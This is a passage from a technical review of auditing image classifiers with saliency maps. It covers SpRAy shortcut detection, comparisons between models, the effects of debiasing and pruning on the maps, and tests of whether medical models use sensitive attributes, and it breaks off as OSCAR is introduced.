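The eigengap disappears when groups overlap too much. Lapuschkin and colleagues showed this with random numbers drawn around four centres, each two units from the next. The gap indicated four groups when the standard deviation was 0.2 or 0.4, but no clear gap appeared at 0.8.

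### The source tag and the aeroplane border

Lapuschkin and colleagues had already noticed the source tag on the horse pictures while inspecting individual maps from the Fisher vector model, so it served as a test of whether SpRAy could find the tag unaided. The eigenvalues for that model's horse maps had clear gaps after the third and fourth values. The four groups showed a horse and rider, a tag on an upright picture, a tag on a wide picture, and hurdles with other show-jumping equipment.

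Grouping the photographs themselves did not reveal the tag, because it covers few pixels and the photographs grouped by scenery and colour. The deep network's maps also formed a single dense group. Comparing the two models' accuracy would have led an auditor to examine classes such as birds, dogs and sheep, where the models differed most, rather than horses, where they were almost equal.

Cutting and pasting the tag confirmed that the Fisher vector model relied on it. Cutting it out also removed the high scores from that corner of the map and left the rest unchanged.

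The hurdles show why a difference in performance between groups of images is weaker evidence. Both models detected more of the horses in pictures with hurdles, which suggests that both used the hurdles. But the deep network's maps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees. Pictures with hurdles often show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and this pose probably explains why the deep network did better on them.

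SpRAy revealed the previously unknown blue border on aeroplane pictures. The eigenvalues for the deep network's aeroplane maps had unusually large gaps between them, and one small group of maps highlighted the top and bottom edges of the image. An average over the class would have shown little sign of this pattern, because only a small share of the network's saliency fell outside the aeroplanes overall.

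Lapuschkin and colleagues then tried other ways of making the pictures square, and all of them lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise in the border lowered it most, and plain sky blue lowered it less than cropping did. On pictures of other things, adding a plain border of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score, especially when the border was above and below the picture. This fits the training data, since photos taken towards the sky tend to be empty at the top and bottom.

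### Ranking the classes of ImageNet

Reading eigenvalues by hand is practical for twenty classes but not for the thousand in ImageNet. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore gave each class a single score, τ. They clustered its spectral embedding several times and averaged the separability of the results:

τ = average over clusterings of (scatter between groups / scatter within groups)

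A high τ means that the class's maps form tight groups far apart, so the auditor inspects the classes with the highest τ first.

Anders and colleagues first tried the score on handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they coloured a fifth of its images and trained a separate network. Six networks had a high τ. Five of these had learned the colour, since their accuracy fell below 30% when every test image had it. The sixth, for the digit 1, was a false alarm or close to one. The network for the digit 8 often mistook coloured digits for an 8, but its τ was close to zero, so the score missed this shortcut.

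They then applied the method to a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet. To check the ranking, they looked for likely shortcuts in the 20 classes with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Within the top 20, a higher τ was a good predictor of a likely shortcut. In the other two sets it was little better than chance, and a few of the lowest-ranked classes also contained likely shortcuts. The researchers identified the shortcuts themselves, using what they called their "subjective human understanding". An auditor can use the score to decide where to start, but a low score doesn't rule out a shortcut.

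The groups led to several suspicious patterns:

- "Laptop" contained many near-copies of one computer-generated picture, with different designs on the lid.
- "Garbage truck" had a recurring watermark in the lower left corner.
- "Carton" had a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle and another in Latin letters at the lower right, which also appeared in other classes.
- "Stole" had a group in which the maps highlighted the heads of mannequins.
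- "Mountain bike" had a group with a grey border and a watermark.

A pattern found this way is only a candidate shortcut. Anders and colleagues added some of the artefacts to every validation image and measured accuracy on 100 of the classes. Accuracy collapsed when they added the cutting pattern from "jigsaw puzzle". The garbage truck watermark made little difference, although the maps had highlighted it strongly.

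Some patterns separated better when the researchers used relevance scores from inside the network instead of pixel scores. For "swimming trunks", the separation was clearest at an intermediate layer. The two most distinct groups at that layer contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. The third most distinct of the 32 groups showed bare male torsos, which the researchers considered a shortcut. An auditor who checked only the most distinct group would have missed it.

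Searching a network's inner activations for odd images, without using saliency maps, can miss shortcuts. Anders and colleagues tested an outlier detector designed for backdoors on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When they put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures, the detector ranked the images no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.5. When they instead put the patch on pictures of other things and relabelled them "airplane", the AUC was 1.0. The patch was the only evidence for the label in the relabelled pictures, whereas a natural shortcut appears alongside the real object.

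### Cues that do not form a group

SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it has difficulty with a cue whose position varies between images. Suppose one map has all its saliency on a tag in the left corner, a second on the same tag in the right corner, and a third on a horse in the middle. All three maps are equally far from one another, so SpRAy has no basis for grouping the first two. The horse tag formed two groups because its position differed between upright and wide pictures. Pooling saliency by named segment, as Hinns and Martens do, can avoid this splitting.

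Aligning the images helps when they share an anatomy. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes warping brain-scan maps to a standard template before grouping, so that each cell covers about the same part of the brain in every patient. But warping would scatter an artefact that is fixed to the scanner's frame, so it makes sense to group the unwarped maps as well. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) also reports a brain-scan audit with SpRAy. For photographs, the auditor can average each feature's scores from an inner layer over all positions, which discards location.

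A diffuse cue such as a colour cast has no location to compare. Its saliency may cover the whole image or follow the object's outline, so the map may look like that of a model that uses the object properly. Examining inner layers can also help if the network represents colour and shape with different features.

Rare cues are hard to isolate because each picture must link to k others. If k is 7 and only five pictures carry a tag, each tagged picture has just four other tagged pictures to link to. At least three of its seven links must go to untagged pictures, so the five can't form a separate group. Lowering k makes small groups possible but also breaks large ones into fragments. Hinns and Martens also note that a model may use a shortcut consistently without every map showing it, which makes the visible group even smaller.

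Groups can also reflect pose, layout or duplicated pictures. Maps that highlight a horse's head on the left may fall into a different group from maps that highlight it on the right, even though the model uses the head in both. Other groups may contain pictures that seem to have nothing in common. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020) reports a trial of the original SpRAy with the number of groups fixed at four. Two groups had only 14 and 4 images, and the photographs did not separate well when plotted by group. The paper's alternative method forms groups using each image together with its map. This may make the groups easier to describe, but it also lets scenery influence the grouping, which Lapuschkin and colleagues avoided by using maps alone.

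### A test on known shortcuts

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, measured how well SpRAy could recover shortcuts they already knew about. They wanted it to label every image by its cue, because many methods for correcting a model need such labels. They used a ResNet-18 CNN and five datasets:

- *Squares* contains artificial images in which the brightness of a small square determines the class and the brightness of the background is the shortcut.
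- *Smiling* contains celebrity portraits with a watermark in the lower right corner, which is usually more opaque if the person is smiling.
- *Blond* contains portraits classified by hair colour, with the person's sex as the shortcut.
- *Camelyon17* contains tissue images classified by the presence of breast cancer, with the colour cast of two hospitals as the shortcut.
- *Follicles* contains microscope images of ovarian follicles classified by maturity, with size as the shortcut.

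For each of the first four, they made two versions with 1,000 images each. In the "symmetric" version, the cue agreed with the label in 98% of images in both classes, leaving ten exceptions per class. In the "asymmetric" version, one class had ten exceptions and the other was evenly divided. Follicles kept its natural imbalance. The table gives the number of exceptions SpRAy identified, calculated from the published group sizes and percentages.

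| Dataset | Exceptions identified | Images marked as exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 19 of 20 | 21 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 9 of 10 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 13 of 20 | 42 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | no usable groups | – |
| Blond, symmetric | no usable groups | – |
| Blond, asymmetric | no usable groups | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 8 of 10 in one class, no usable groups in the other | 11 |
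| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 9 of 10 | 11 |
| Follicles | 162 of 239 | 237 |

SpRAy gave usable labels for both classes in five of the nine cases, and nearly perfect ones only for Squares. In the cases where it failed, the networks did use the cue. On the asymmetric Smiling data, the network's accuracy on the worst combination of label and watermark was 1.0%, so it clearly relied on the watermark. The watermark also stayed in the same corner, which should have made it easier for SpRAy to detect. But the watermark appeared in every portrait and varied only in opacity, so the maps may have been too similar to separate.

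The diffuse colour cast is a more likely cause of some of SpRAy's errors than the small number of exceptions. In the evenly divided class of the asymmetric Camelyon17 data, each hospital supplied 250 images, yet only about two thirds of SpRAy's labels were right, compared with the half expected from guessing.

An auditor can notice a shortcut without labelling every image correctly, which makes the task easier in one respect. In the symmetric Smiling data, 13 of the 42 marked portraits were true exceptions, compared with about one expected in a random selection of that size. A careful person might have recognised the pattern from them. But an auditor who doesn't know the shortcut has a much harder task than Delzer and Bender, who knew which cue they were looking for and adjusted the settings until the groups matched it. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce their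 results.

### What a person still has to supply

Delzer and Bender formed the groups in that study largely by hand. They tried four automatic clustering methods on the spectral embeddings, but these "almost never produced usable labels", probably because the groups differed so much in size. So they plotted the embeddings in ViRelAy, a program for viewing such plots, and drew boundaries around the clusters. They also compared t-SNE with UMAP, another layout method. UMAP usually separated the groups more sharply but tended to split the largest one, which could mislead an auditor who doesn't know how many groups to expect.

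The choice of layer mattered most. For Squares, an intermediate layer separated bright and dark backgrounds better than the next-to-last layer, while the other datasets generally needed one of the deepest layers. Maps that were easy to read did not reliably give better groups than maps that looked poor. An auditor therefore has to try several layers and plots, with no known answer to check the results against.

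Some apparent failures would have been useful in a real audit. In Camelyon17, SpRAy picked out images partly covered by a black bar that appeared only in the healthy class. In Blond, it often grouped portraits by background colour. Delzer and Bender counted these as distractions from the intended cues and had no labels to investigate them with. An auditor searching for unknown shortcuts would want to test both by adding the bar or changing the background and rerunning the model.

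Mistakes in the labels also affect attempts to correct the model. One correction method, RR-ClArC, retrains a network to respond less to the direction in its activations that represents the cue. On the symmetric Smiling data, it raised average accuracy across the four combinations of label and watermark from 51.3% to 68.7% with true labels, but only to 57.0% with SpRAy's. Part of this gap comes from choosing the final model with two validation images in each of the smallest groups.

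Counterfactual knowledge distillation works without grouping. An image generator alters each picture until the model changes its answer, and a person judges whether the true class has changed too. If a portrait still shows the same expression but its watermark has become bolder, the edit shows that the model relies on the watermark. The method raised average accuracy to 79.6% on the symmetric Smiling data and from 76.2% to 87.2% on the asymmetric Blond data, where SpRAy had found nothing usable. It brought no improvement on the asymmetric Camelyon17 data, and Delzer and Bender could not tell from the altered tissue images what had gone wrong. They also replaced the human judge with a second network trained on balanced data, so the results depend on a reliable judge.

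Delzer and Bender knew of no widely applicable alternative to SpRAy for labelling groups, except manual labelling. Achara and colleagues have since grouped shortcut maps built from three models, but their approach starts from an attribute the auditor already suspects. Delzer and Bender studied only one architecture, two-class tasks and one intended shortcut per dataset, so SpRAy's success rate may differ in other settings.

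Interpreting even a clear group requires knowledge of the subject. Anders and colleagues treated the cutting pattern of jigsaw puzzles as an artefact, although interlocking pieces are arguably what makes a picture a jigsaw puzzle. Follicles require specialist knowledge, because growing ones are usually larger but the proper criterion is the number of cell layers. An auditor who didn't know this could mistake a group based on size for sound biology.

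## Comparing the maps of different models

An auditor who has found a suspicious pattern in one model may want to know whether a second model shares it, or whether further training has removed it. The auditor can run both models on the same images and compare their saliency maps. Maps can also differ for reasons unrelated to the cues the models use, so the auditor has to rule these out before concluding that the models use different cues.

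### What to hold fixed

Both models should receive the same images, cropped in the same way. Many programs trim the edges of a photograph before passing it to a network. If only one model's images are trimmed, that model may never receive a tag in the corner.

The maps should also be computed for the same class. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) gives an example in which two networks used similar parts of a photograph, but one correctly classified it as "home theater" and the other as "television". Maps computed for each network's own prediction would explain two different classes.

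The saliency method and its settings must also match, including the reference input and the treatment of signs. Different architectures have no layers in common, so for methods that use an inner layer, the auditor can only choose layers at a similar depth. If one map has a 7 by 7 grid and the other a 14 by 14 grid, averaging the finer map down is safer than stretching the coarser one. The auditor then needs to normalise each model's maps separately, as in the ink study.

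Some differences between maps remain after these steps. Suppose one model's class scores are exactly twice another's. The two models choose the same class for every image and rely on the same cues, but the first is more confident and its gradients are twice as large. Subtracting one gradient map from the other would show a difference in every region the models use. The saliency method may also work worse on one of the architectures, as Grad-CAM does with linear attention. Two networks with the same design and training data can also have different maps by chance.

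### Retrained models as a yardstick

Training starts from random weights and usually takes the images in random order, both of which are set by a number called the seed. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, measured how much such choices alone can change the maps. They used 77,483 chest X-rays to train and test a DenseNet-121 that detects oedema (here, fluid in the lungs), then repeated the training with other seeds. Accuracy stayed close to 76%.

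For each pair of networks, they trained a simple linear classifier to tell which network a map came from. If its accuracy is M, then

consistency = 1 − average over pairs of 2 × |M − 0.5|

Consistency ranges from 0, when the classifier always tells the maps apart, to 1, when it can't tell them apart. SHAP maps of the X-ray networks scored 0.33, which means the classifier was right about 83% of the time. Integrated gradients scored 0.17. A support vector machine, an older kind of model, scored 0.94 on handwritten digits.

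If one network's scores in an empty corner were always slightly higher than the other's, the linear classifier could separate the two sets of maps perfectly even though both highlighted the lungs. A consistency of 0.33 therefore does not mean that two thirds of the map changed. Watson and colleagues wanted a measure that would detect small changes, and theirs may be too sensitive for an auditor who cares about which regions a model relies on.

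Later work that compared models more coarsely found more stability. Achara and colleagues retrained their models with several seeds and compared how each model ranked the regions of an image. For both architectures tested, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, the correlations between models changed little from seed to seed. But changing the seed can also have large effects. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports controlled experiments with three networks trained on the same data from different seeds. In one setting, one network showed what the paper calls aligned explainability, another showed inverted explainability, and the third was unexplainable.

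To find out whether a difference between maps comes from the kind of model (its architecture or training method), an auditor needs retrained copies of each kind. Three copies of model A and three of model B give six pairs of the same kind and nine mixed pairs. If the maps correlate at 0.60 on average within a kind and at 0.58 between kinds, the kind of model makes hardly any difference. If the mixed pairs correlate at only 0.30, it probably matters. With one copy of each, the auditor can't tell these cases apart, but can still report that the two networks have different maps and test which image regions each one relies on.

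### Measures that can disagree

Rank correlation compares the order in which two maps place all the pixels or regions. Overlap of the top regions looks only at the highest-scoring ones. A common version is the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × (pixels in both sets) / (pixels in the first set + pixels in the second set)

Structural similarity, or SSIM, multiplies the covariance factor described earlier by a similar factor for the maps' average levels, both computed within small windows. Without the stabilising constants, it is

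SSIM = [2μ_A μ_B / (μ_A² + μ_B²)] × [2σ_AB / (σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where μ_A and μ_B are the average levels of the two maps.

The table compares three invented maps of a horse picture with a fourth, map A. It treats the six regions as one window.

| Map | Tag | Head | Body | Legs | Grass | Sky | Rank correlation with A | Dice, top region | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | – | – | – |
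| B | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.14 | 1 | 1.00 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0 | −0.15 |

Map A is concentrated on the tag and map D on the horse's head, yet their rank correlation is 0.94 because only the top two regions have swapped ranks. Maps A and B are both concentrated on the tag, but their rank correlation is slightly negative because the tiny scores of the other regions are in reverse order. SSIM is higher for A and B than for A and D. It is also low for A and C, which rank the regions in the same order, because C spreads its saliency over the whole picture.

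For an auditor worried about a tag, overlap of the top regions is the most relevant measure, but it can't distinguish A from C. Reporting it with rank correlation covers more cases. The auditor should choose the measures before looking at the results, because comparing maps by eye is also unreliable. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that in the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, some measures separated maps that looked very similar.

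### CNNs and transformers

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, asked how much of an image each kind of network needs. They divided 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 7 by 7 grids, blurred most of the patches, and searched for minimal sets of visible patches that kept the probability of the predicted class at 90% or more of its original value. An image usually had several such sets.

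They next removed patches from each set one at a time and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half of the original probability. A high count means the network's confidence declines gradually as more patches are removed. The researchers call such networks compositional. They call a network disjunctive if it needs few patches and can use any of several combinations, but loses confidence quickly when part of a combination is missing.

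For four of the networks, they repeated the search with grey in place of blur.

| Network | Kind | Patches per set, blur | Patches per set, grey | Smaller sets, blur | Smaller sets, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | older CNN | 7.28 | 7.65 | 297 | 234 |
| ConvNeXt-T | CNN with transformer-like design | 6.14 | 6.98 | 5,360 | 769 |
| Swin-T | transformer | 8.01 | 6.99 | 7,268 | 1,374 |
| LeViT-256 | transformer taught by a CNN | 5.50 | 6.33 | 254 | 235 |

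Swin-T needs more patches than ResNet50 when the rest of the image is blurred, but fewer when it is replaced with grey. A claim that transformers need more of the image than CNNs would therefore depend on how the researcher hides the rest. The models still differ in the number of smaller sets after the switch from blur to grey, but by much less.

Retraining showed which differences exceed chance. Over three seeds, the average set had 8.20 patches for Swin-T (standard deviation 0.07) and 5.99 for a ResNet50 with modern training (standard deviation 0.13), a gap far larger than the variation between seeds. DeiT-S, another transformer, averaged 8.01 with a standard deviation of 0.74, so these runs don't show that its set size differs from Swin-T's.

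Jiang and colleagues found that the gradual decline in confidence depended strongly on the normalisation layers, which rescale features inside the network, and that attention was not the main cause. Batch normalisation, common in older CNNs, rescales each feature separately, while layer normalisation, common in transformers, rescales an image's features together. Switching from layer to batch normalisation cut the number of smaller sets from 3,090 to 673 in a version of ConvNeXt and from 4,276 to 943 in a version of Swin. Large sets have more subsets than small ones, which inflates some of the counts, but the two ConvNeXt versions had sets of almost equal size (6.56 and 6.50 patches). Narrowing the area that each feature draws on reduced the number of smaller sets by only about 40%. Training a transformer to imitate a CNN also made it behave more like one.

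Newer studies don't support a simple division between CNNs and transformers. Kelly and colleagues compared 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet images, searching for a small set of pixels that kept the predicted class when all other pixels were set to zero. These sets covered 5% to 8% of the image for ConvNeXt and EVA (a family of large transformers), 13% to 14% for ResNet152, 10% to 16% for standard vision transformers, and 23% to 25% for Inception, another CNN. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) also found that ResNet50 and Swin-T needed very few pixels to keep the class, while MobileNet, a small CNN, needed more.

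Kelly and colleagues criticise the 90% threshold because it is relative. If a network is only 30% confident in its answer, a set of patches passes at 27%, even if another class scores higher. Their own rule requires the class to keep the highest score but sets no minimum confidence, so the network may have very low confidence on some of their sets. A small set may also mean that a network still classifies blanked-out images well, rather than that it normally uses little of the picture.

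The sets also overlapped little between networks. The average Dice coefficient between EVA Giant and Inception V4 was 0.14. Their sets differ so much in size that it could reach only about 0.38, even if the smaller set always lay inside the larger. Size does not explain the 0.29 for EVA Giant and ConvNeXt, whose sets are similar in size and could reach about 0.9. However, an image can contain several sufficient sets, and the search reports only the one it ranks highest. The study also used published networks without retraining them, so it can't separate the effect of architecture from chance variation between training runs.

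Cross-testing tests more directly whether two networks use the same evidence. Jiang and colleagues computed a map for one network and used it to run the insertion test on another, starting from a blurred image. They rescaled the score so that 0 is the second network's confidence on the fully blurred image and 1 is its confidence on the original.

ConvNeXt-T scored 0.82 with maps from VGG19, an older CNN, but VGG19 scored only 0.65 with maps from ConvNeXt-T. Both scored about 0.94 with their own maps. The researchers concluded that older CNNs use a smaller range of features, which newer networks mostly share. Part of the asymmetry may arise because newer networks handle partly blurred images better.

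The choice of saliency method also affected these comparisons. When Jiang and colleagues replaced their main method, iGOS++, with Score-CAM, LeViT-256 no longer resembled the other transformer taught by a CNN. On LeViT-256, Score-CAM had a deletion score of 0.433, compared with 0.117 for iGOS++ (lower is better). Jiang and colleagues suspect that Score-CAM highlights irrelevant areas in that network.

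### Noise in the foreground and background

Changing the image can reveal differences between models that their maps do not. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added random noise either to the object or to its background and measured accuracy each time. They used about 5,000 test photographs in ten classes, with hand-drawn object masks. Their measure is

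relative foreground sensitivity = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

where a_bg is accuracy with noise in the background, a_fg is accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average. If the accuracies are 90% and 70%, the result is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. If they are 60% and 40%, the gap is the same but the result is 0.2. A negative value means that background noise does more harm.

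Adversarial training teaches a network to resist tiny changes designed to fool it. ResNets trained this way had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity of all the groups, much lower than that of ordinary ResNets. This was surprising because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to being easy to fool. A second test supported this result. Adversarially trained ResNets were among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the background was plain grey. Networks trained by contrastive methods, which learn by matching related images or captions, also tended to be more sensitive to the background.

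Transformers became relatively more sensitive to the object as the noise increased, while ResNets changed little. At low noise, transformers sometimes had lower relative sensitivity than ResNets, so a comparison at a single noise level could have ranked either family higher.

The Grad-CAM maps did not show these large differences in sensitivity. Moayeri and colleagues kept the part of each map above a threshold of 0.5 and measured its overlap with the object. The average overlap was similar across models. The threshold may be partly responsible, because it discards weak saliency spread over a wide background. An auditor who compared only these maps would have concluded that adversarial training made no difference to background use.

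Some background effects may be common to many models. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) sampled 40 ImageNet classifiers from 103 architecture families and reports that a combination of object and background that is hard for one classifier is also hard for others, and in other images. One combination that passed its threshold on both image sets was a cat in front of a concrete wall. If two models are tested on different images, such combinations can create a difference unrelated to the models.

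### Before and after debiasing

Debiasing methods try to stop a model from treating groups differently. Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues, in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, tested in 2025 whether such methods also move saliency away from the attribute in question. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise smiling in celebrity portraits, chosen so that wearing a necktie predicted the label to a controlled degree. They then applied several debiasing methods and compared the maps before and after within a rectangle around the necktie. Besides the share of saliency in the rectangle, they measured

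average drop = average over pixels in the rectangle of (saliency before − saliency after)

and the fraction of those pixels whose saliency fell.

RR-ClArC, the correction method that Delzer and Bender also tried, removed almost all the necktie saliency in most groups of portraits. A related method, A-ClArC, reduced it in every group. Both methods also made the model treat people with and without neckties more equally, but reduced its accuracy. An adversarial method that optimises fairness directly had the best fairness score. It did well on the numerical saliency measures, but its averaged maps looked much like the original model's.

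Adjusting the decision threshold left the maps unchanged, as expected, because it changes only the score at which the model outputs "smiling", not the network itself. Decisions can therefore become fairer without any change in how the network uses the necktie.

The average drop in saliency can mislead when maps keep their signs. If the necktie's saliency goes from −0.4 before debiasing to −0.1 afterwards, the model relies on the necktie less, but the average drop is −0.3, which looks like a failure. Taking absolute values first gives a drop of 0.3. This correction matters here because the original model's maps had strongly negative saliency on the neckties of smiling people. A debiased model may also have lower saliency everywhere merely because it is less confident, so the share of saliency on the necktie is a useful check.

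### Before and after pruning

Pruning removes a network's least important weights, and further training (fine-tuning) recovers some of the lost accuracy. Comparing the original network with the pruned one therefore mixes the effects of pruning and fine-tuning. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, separated them by also fine-tuning the original vision transformer without pruning it. The table gives average insertion and deletion scores for the saliency maps of 2,000 images, along with the deletion score for removing pixels in random order.

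| Network | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Deletion, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7% | 0.78 | 0.599 | 0.216 | 0.394 |
| Fine-tuned only | 81.6% | 0.89 | 0.708 | 0.210 | 0.385 |
| 70% of weights pruned, then fine-tuned | 80.4% | 0.86 | 0.662 | 0.180 | 0.317 |
| 90% of weights pruned, then fine-tuned | 61.5% | 0.59 | 0.354 | 0.084 | 0.093 |

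The 70% pruned network has a better insertion score than the original network but a worse one than the network that was only fine-tuned. Fine-tuning made the model more confident, which raises the insertion curve regardless of the map's quality, so the pruned network's gain over the original doesn't show that pruning improved the maps. When Zhang divided each score by the model's confidence, the results for the first three networks were similar, at 0.770, 0.790 and 0.766.

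The deletion scores are misleading in a different way. The 90% pruned network has by far the best score because it loses confidence whichever pixels are removed. Removing pixels at random scores almost as well as following the map, whose advantage over a random order falls from 0.18 for the original network to 0.01 for the pruned one.

Zhang also looked for the smallest sets of internal units that reproduced the model's decisions about a class. These sets were slightly larger after pruning (15.8% of units, up from 15.0%), so the decisions had not become simpler. Across 100 classes, changes in the size of these sets had no clear relation to changes in the map scores. The study's uncertainty ranges cover the choice of classes but not repeated fine-tuning, so they don't show how much the results would vary from one run to another.

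### Same map, different features

Two models can produce the same map but use different properties of the same region. For example, one may recognise an apple by its red colour and the other by its outline. Cross-testing wouldn't separate these models either, because revealing the apple reveals both properties. Testing them on a grey apple and a red cube would, because each object has only one of the properties.

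In *Learning Visual Representations for Transfer Learning by Suppressing Texture*, Mishra, Shah and colleagues (2020) drew a stronger conclusion from maps than maps can support. They trained a network partly on images with smoothed textures, found that its Grad-CAM maps covered more of the object than an ordinary network's, and took this as a sign that it attended more to overall shape. But a network that uses texture all over the object can also produce a wide map, and their main figure shows only examples that the new network classified correctly and the ordinary one did not. Their better evidence is a test on sketches, which contain almost no texture. The new network classified 24.5% correctly, and the ordinary one 13.0%.

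Similar maps can also come from different calculations inside the network. *Playing the network backward* compared trained networks with partly randomised versions, tracing the routes by which individual features affected the output. Across images, the similarity between the two versions' maps was only weakly related to the similarity between their routes, with rank correlations no stronger than 0.19.

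The reverse also happens, and models with different maps can behave identically. Let x1 and x2 again be the strengths of an object and a tag, and suppose the two are equal in every available image. Every model of the form

f = w × x1 + (1 − w) × x2

then gives the same output on those images, whatever the value of w. Gradient × input gives the object w × x1 and the tag (1 − w) × x2, so the map depends entirely on w. With w = 1 the model relies only on the object, and with w = 0 only on the tag. The seed may determine which of these models training produces. Here the maps reveal a real difference, which would affect the output as soon as an image lacked the tag. In other cases the difference is not real, as when LRP gives different maps for two ways of writing the same function.

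A difference between maps is therefore a reason to edit the images and run both models again. If cutting out the tag changes one model's output but not the other's, the auditor can say that the models differ in how much they rely on it. To attribute that difference to architecture, debiasing or pruning, the auditor also needs retrained copies of the models and, where one model had extra training, a control given the same extra training without the debiasing or pruning.

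### Settings to report

Another auditor needs the following details to repeat a comparison and judge its result:

- the number of images, how the auditor chose and cropped them, and whether both models classified them correctly
- the class explained, and whether the map explains its score, its probability or a difference between classes
- the saliency method and its settings, including the reference input, the layer, and the fill for any hidden patches
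- the original resolution of each map, the common grid, the normalisation and the treatment of signs
- each model's accuracy and mean confidence on these images
- the similarity measures, the cutoff for the top regions and the value expected by chance
- the number of retrained copies, with the similarity within each kind of model as well as between kinds
- any control model, and the result of removing pixels in random order
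- the effect on each model's output of editing the regions where the maps differ

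## Testing whether a model uses cues tied to a sensitive attribute

Auditors of medical models often want to know whether a patient's sex, race or age affects the diagnosis. These attributes are harder to check than an ink mark or a source tag, because auditors can't draw a mask around them or paste them into another image. Some researchers look for the attribute in the model's internal features. Others compare the model's saliency maps with those of an attribute model, a network trained to recognise the attribute.

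### An encoded attribute may go unused

A model can encode an attribute without using it. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains this with two tasks that share features. Suppose the last layer before the output has two features, x1 and x2. The disease score is x1 + x2, and the patient's sex determines x1 − x2. A new classifier can then predict the patient's sex perfectly from the two features, but if the sum and the difference are unrelated, sex has no effect on the disease score.

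Brown and colleagues demonstrated the difference experimentally. They gave chest X-ray networks a second output that predicted the patient's age, and varied how much this output strengthened or weakened the age information in the features. They trained 125 versions on a balanced dataset and 125 on a biased one, in which patients with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) were on average 11.2 years older than the others. Some versions from each dataset encoded age about equally well: a new classifier could predict it from their features with an average error of about nine years. Among these versions, performance varied by about 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on the balanced dataset and by 47% in those trained on the biased one.

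The test for a shortcut is whether unfairness rises with the amount of age information across the model versions. Unfairness rose strongly on the biased data (a rank correlation of 0.67), weakly on the original data (0.22) and not detectably on the balanced data. The test can also provide evidence against a suspected shortcut. A skin model encoded age strongly, and its performance on acne varied by up to 53% per decade of age, but changing the amount of age information made no clear difference (p = 0.07). The test could have missed a weak shortcut, but something else probably caused most of the unfairness.

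*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that models for X-rays, eye images and skin images all encode demographic attributes, and concludes that this encoding leads to unequal performance. The results of Brown and colleagues support the narrower conclusion that encoded information does harm when the training data link it to the label.

The largest comparison of encoding and use so far is by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They computed embeddings of 230,697 X-rays with six pretrained networks and trained linear classifiers on them to detect ten findings. They then subtracted everything in the embeddings that a linear formula could predict from a given attribute, retrained the classifiers and recorded the fall in AUC. Of the 24 attributes, sex was the easiest to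 predict from the embeddings (AUC 0.942), but removing it lowered the classifiers' AUC by less than 0.001. The largest fall, 0.018, came from removing heart failure, which was harder to predict (0.774). The strength of the association between an attribute and a finding explained about half of the variation in these effects.

A small fall in AUC is weak evidence that the original classifier did not use the attribute. The retrained classifier can compensate with other features, so the fall measures how much the task depends on the attribute. The subtraction also removes only linear information, and a small neural network could still predict sex from what remained with an AUC of 0.97. When Kim and colleagues removed nonlinear information about five of the attributes, the attributes' order of importance stayed the same. But Achara and colleagues found that a similar linear test can miss a shortcut.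 They took models that had clearly learned a shortcut and deleted the direction that best predicted sex from their features, and the models' predictions hardly changed.

Unequal performance doesn't prove that a model uses the attribute either. When Kim and colleagues removed race from the embeddings, the AUC gap between racial groups barely changed, from 0.071 to 0.070. Glocker and colleagues set a threshold so that a network wrongly reported "no finding" for 20% of patients overall, and the rate for Black patients was 23%. After they resampled the test set to match age and disease rates across racial groups, the rate for Black patients fell to 20%, but a gap in detecting pleural effusion remained.

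A more direct test is to change the encoded attribute and observe the output. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) reports such a test on a network that recognises individual animals. When the researchers shifted the network's features towards the opposite sex, for 24% of images the prediction changed from an animal of the same sex as the one pictured to an animal of the opposite sex. Fewer than 1% of images then had features outside the normal range, so the shift probably changed the apparent sex without destroying the other information in the features.

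The distinction also holds outside vision. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that, in a language model, the features that best revealed whether a statement was truthful overlapped only weakly with the features that affected the output.

### How OSCAR compares three models

The three-model comparison that Achara and colleagues introduced in December 2025 is called OSCAR (Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations). It works as follows:

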